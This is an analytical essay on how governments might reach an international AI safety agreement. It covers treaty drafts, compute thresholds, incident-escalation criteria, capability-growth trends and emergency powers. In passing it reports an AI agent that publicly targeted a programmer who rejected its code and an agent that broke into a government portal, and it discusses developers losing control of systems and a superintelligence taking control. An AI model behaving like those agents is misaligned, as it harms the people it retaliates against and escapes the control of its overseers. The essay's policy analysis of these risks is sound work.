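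Other preparations need no treaty. Chatham House recommends that governments agree on red lines, meaning types or levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable, and decide beforehand what happens when someone crosses one. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies and send teams of experts across borders, as the World Health Organization does during outbreaks. Developers would build in ways to shut a model down.

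The paper also calls for back-channels between governments. The US-China incident channel promised in September 2026 is an example, and shared red lines would help the two sides decide which incidents to report. The expert teams would start among allies that already share intelligence, so the US and China would need a separate arrangement to investigate an incident together.

### The Kigali Amendment

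Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of an off-the-shelf agreement comes from the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 a group of island states, followed by the United States, Canada and Mexico, proposed adding HFCs to the treaty. India and the Gulf states were among those that resisted. Governments finally adopted the change in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

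The American-led draft had been ready for years by then, which Wilkinson and colleagues think sped up the final agreement. They also credit informal talks where delegates could explore ideas without committing their governments, and suggest that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI could offer the same opportunity.

The Kigali Amendment is good evidence for drafting early, but no disaster prompted it. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and negotiators later won over reluctant countries by giving them more time. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use of HFCs from 2024, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states got until 2028. The amendment also built on a treaty that already had a fund, trade restrictions and nearly every country as a member, whereas the United States and China have no AI treaty to amend.

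### Two designs for an AI treaty

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the upper limit, so the draft would stop companies from training new models as large as existing ones.

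Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they would need to reach the upper limit is:

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

That assumes perfect efficiency. At 50% efficiency it would take four years, so a cheat with one small hidden cluster would progress slowly. The same cluster could reach the lower threshold in about two weeks.

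The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations.

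They also accept that governments are not ready to sign, so they sketch a path in stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They test verification methods and negotiate limits.
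4. The full agreement takes effect.

The incident channel belongs to the second stage, although the United States and China have not yet made the cyberattack pledge from the first stage. Two later stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and then its development.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive treaty, under which frontier development could continue unless a model failed an inspection. AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and inspect every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and both the United States and China would need to take part.

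Governments might accept this more easily, since it would not stop any model until an institute found a problem. But it depends heavily on tests that Britain's institute says cannot certify a system as safe. For security reasons, each institute might get deep access only to models from its own country, so Washington would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. A fixed limit mostly requires the two sides to agree on how much computing took place, though they would still have to choose the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

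### Deciding which incidents count

Hotlines and emergency powers need a rule for when to use them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it falls within the rules' scope. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a system. For other incidents, assessors consider whether there is a pattern of similar cases, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the incident was a near miss.

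The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: governments need to coordinate (5) | State-backed cyber-espionage using Claude; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites that fed disinformation into chatbots' training data |
| Alert: governments should share information (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
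| Discard: no international response (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; reported Israeli use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later attacked a school |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. However, the researchers tested their own criteria on only ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

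They also found that existing laws often require proof of harm before anyone has to report an incident. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief may have made many copies. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of the worst diseases, such as smallpox. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, if its developer had lost control of it.

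### A first crisis that cannot be undone

Relying on a crisis to produce an agreement works only if the crisis is bad enough to change governments' minds and mild enough to leave them in charge afterward. The *International Agreement* holds that humanity could probably survive a war, an engineered pathogen or mass unemployment caused by AI, but could not recover from a superintelligence that took control. It therefore calls for an agreement that stops anyone from building even one.

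Smaller crises may come first, as Leicht expects, but governments may draw the wrong lesson from them. After a wave of AI cyberattacks, governments would have good reason to regulate hacking tools and patch software faster, but they could do both without regulating the training of stronger models. After several manageable incidents, they might even conclude that they can handle whatever comes next.

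Waiting also makes the eventual agreement more demanding. If companies stop before they have trained a dangerous model, inspectors only need to monitor training. The *International Agreement* commentary notes that once such a model exists, governments also have to control its everyday use, which takes far more intrusive inspection.

Preparation alone is therefore a poor safeguard against the dangers that most worry supporters of a treaty. The claim that governments will act only after a crisis could be true all the same, and people can accept it and still find the prospect intolerable.

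### Harms without a single event

A policy window usually opens because of a single event, but some severe harms come from many smaller ones. At its peak, Grok's image tool produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues note that each image might rank as a minor or moderate incident, although together they did severe harm. That harm met the criteria only because assessors could group related cases. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act provides for such grouping.

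Psychological harm is even harder to handle as an incident because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If companies treat this harm as an emergency, the emergency never ends and the label soon loses its meaning, but otherwise nobody escalates it. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do with fraud, which is to set a tolerable level and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. AI companies would first have to measure the same things in the same way, which they do not yet do.

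Doubts about the cause create a different gap. The alleged ricin plot did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Even after a successful attack, a company with evidence of its model's role would have little reason to volunteer it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations that end in a shared public finding, but they accept that no finding will convince everyone.

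A strategy that relies on crises is better suited to dangers that cause dramatic failures with an obvious culprit. Slower dangers, such as a gradual loss of human control over important decisions, might never produce a moment when leaders feel they have to act.

### How much AI changes while diplomats talk

The Chernobyl conventions took 5 months, the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the Pandemic Agreement took 64 months. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months allows *t*/*d* doublings and multiplies capability by

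**2^(*t*/*d*)**.

When *d* is four months, these delays allow 1.25, 7 and 16 doublings.

The best-known measurements also give a figure of about four months. The evaluator METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans need for software tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. The horizon of the best models has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR's November 2026 update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

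The table starts from a horizon of eight hours and assumes working years of 2,000 hours.

| Delay | Doublings at four months | Horizon at the end | Doublings at seven months | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.25 | 19 hours | 0.7 | 13 hours |
| 28 months | 7 | Half a working year | 4 | Three working weeks |
| 64 months | 16 | 262 working years | 9.1 | Just over two working years |

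The 262-year figure is not a reliable forecast, since few trends continue for 16 doublings. But even on the slower trend, AI would change greatly during the negotiation of a treaty that took as long as the Pandemic Agreement.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

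The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

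*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that progress on real work inside AI companies is much slower than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from the chart are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's. If he is right, diplomats have more time than the table suggests, though models would still improve during negotiations. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into more danger.

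A draft treaty would remove only part of the delay. If it cut negotiations from 28 months to 5, they would finish almost six doublings sooner. But pandemic negotiators spent most of their time arguing over who would share what, and a better first draft would not have settled that.

Governments could gain more time with a short standstill agreement, under which companies stop their largest training runs while diplomats negotiate the rest. The nuclear powers set a precedent by pausing tests from 1958 to 1961, although the pause ended before they finished a treaty. A standstill agreement might be the most valuable text to prepare in advance, because it would slow AI progress during the talks.

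### How preparation can go wrong

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write emergency powers that take effect automatically under set conditions. These powers would let officials demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what their systems do. The researchers insist on judicial limits and transparency. These safeguards are needed because temporary powers tend to stay in place. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than 45 years. If the conditions for using AI emergency powers are vague, a leader could take control of powerful models and keep them.

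The *International Agreement* commentary accepts that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argues that the present course is worse because it may leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. That comparison is fair if one expects superintelligence soon but weak otherwise.

An agreement could impose rules on countries excluded from it. Under the same draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and countries outside it could not own large groups of AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre in any country to prevent the development of superintelligence there. The council would review each attack afterward, so the United States and China would judge any attacks they carried out themselves.

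A crisis makes such terms easier to impose, because it leaves little time to consult anyone. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend helping poorer countries prepare, and point out that middle powers can host talks and control important parts of the supply chain. An agreement on chips, for example, could hardly leave out the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

**Exaggerated incidents** are another danger, because a trigger gives governments and companies a reason to overstate what happened. A government could exaggerate a foreign accident to justify trade restrictions, and a company could exaggerate a competitor's accident. Companies would also have a stronger motive to hide their own. Outsiders would find an AI incident even harder to check than the supposed missile gap after Sputnik. A few false alarms could make officials slow to believe reports of a real incident.

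Finally, the belief that agreement is impossible before a crisis can help make it so. If Washington and Beijing each believe the other will accept nothing until a disaster happens, both lose the confidence that restraint requires in the two-state game. Governments may also stop sending senior people to talks they expect to fail. Wilkinson and colleagues guard against this by calling their approach second-best, but a busy minister may remember only what they say about waiting.

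### The case for acting now

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, call for governments to act. They argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead, is an encouraging example. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared. But governments finished the treaty behind it only a few years after Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s. The International Health Regulations are a less encouraging example, since many governments ignored them when COVID-19 arrived.

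Those who want a preventive treaty do not have to believe that it is likely. Suppose that a crisis will come eventually, that there is a probability *p* that it will be irreversible, and that a survivable crisis leads to an adequate agreement with probability *s*. Governments that only prepare succeed with probability (1 − *p*)*s*. If they also try for a treaty now, with probability *a* of success, their overall chance is

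***a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*s*.**

This example sets *s* at 36%, roughly the share of past crises in the earlier comparison that led to binding agreements, and assumes that *p* is 20% and *a* only 5%. Preparation alone then gives a 29% chance of an agreement, and trying early as well raises it to 32%. The gain is small, but it is positive whatever the numbers, provided that a failed attempt does no harm.

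That proviso is the main point of dispute. In this example, a failed early attempt would cancel the benefit only if it cut the chance of agreement after a crisis from 36% to about 31%. That might happen if governments used up their goodwill, or signed a weak treaty and considered the problem solved. But the failed test ban talks of 1958 to 1962 produced the text that the superpowers adopted a year later.

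Leicht cites the EU's AI Act as a warning about starting early. It began as a technical law on consumer products. When AI became a major political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises that lower-level officials had reached, and the law almost failed. It still passed, with new rules for frontier models, so an early draft can end up stronger if it survives a rise in political attention.

Small steps avoid some of this risk because they require less. The United States and China could notify each other of large training runs, share the locations of their biggest data centres, or agree on how to test whether open-weight models help people make biological weapons. Each step would give each side some evidence about how the other behaves. In the two-state game, with the shared danger *c* at 2, a government would switch from racing to holding back if its confidence in its rival rose from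 45% to 55%, even without a disaster.

Laboratory evidence might also help persuade governments to act without a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests by working backwards from results that would convince policymakers. A hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Researchers would have to use harmless substitutes, and officials might dismiss the result as artificial. Still, forecasts were enough to persuade governments to agree to the first international limits on CFCs.

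### Work that both strategies need

Much of the practical work is worth doing whichever side is right.

| Work | Use before a crisis | Use after a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and large data centres | Lets rivals check a first, modest limit | Makes a quick standstill possible |
| Shared definitions of serious incidents | Tells officials when to use the US-China channel | Reduces arguments over whether to respond |
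| Better tests of dangerous abilities | Could persuade governments without a disaster | Show which models to stop |
| Regular contact between American and Chinese experts | Builds trust | Helps them agree on what went wrong |
| Draft treaty texts | Give negotiators a starting point | Save months of writing |

Scholefield and colleagues support both acting before a crisis and preparing for one. They want a treaty now but accept that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they also call it crucial to set up incident reporting. *International Agreement* likewise recommends that governments start on hotlines, chip tracking and verification research while the political will for a full treaty is missing.

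The strategies differ most over concessions. If a preventive treaty is possible, Washington should consider offering Beijing something it wants now, such as looser chip export controls, in return for verified limits on both countries' frontier models. If only a crisis can produce such a deal, it makes more sense to save the offer until Beijing is ready to accept. But the offer will lose value while Washington waits, because China is learning to make its own chips.
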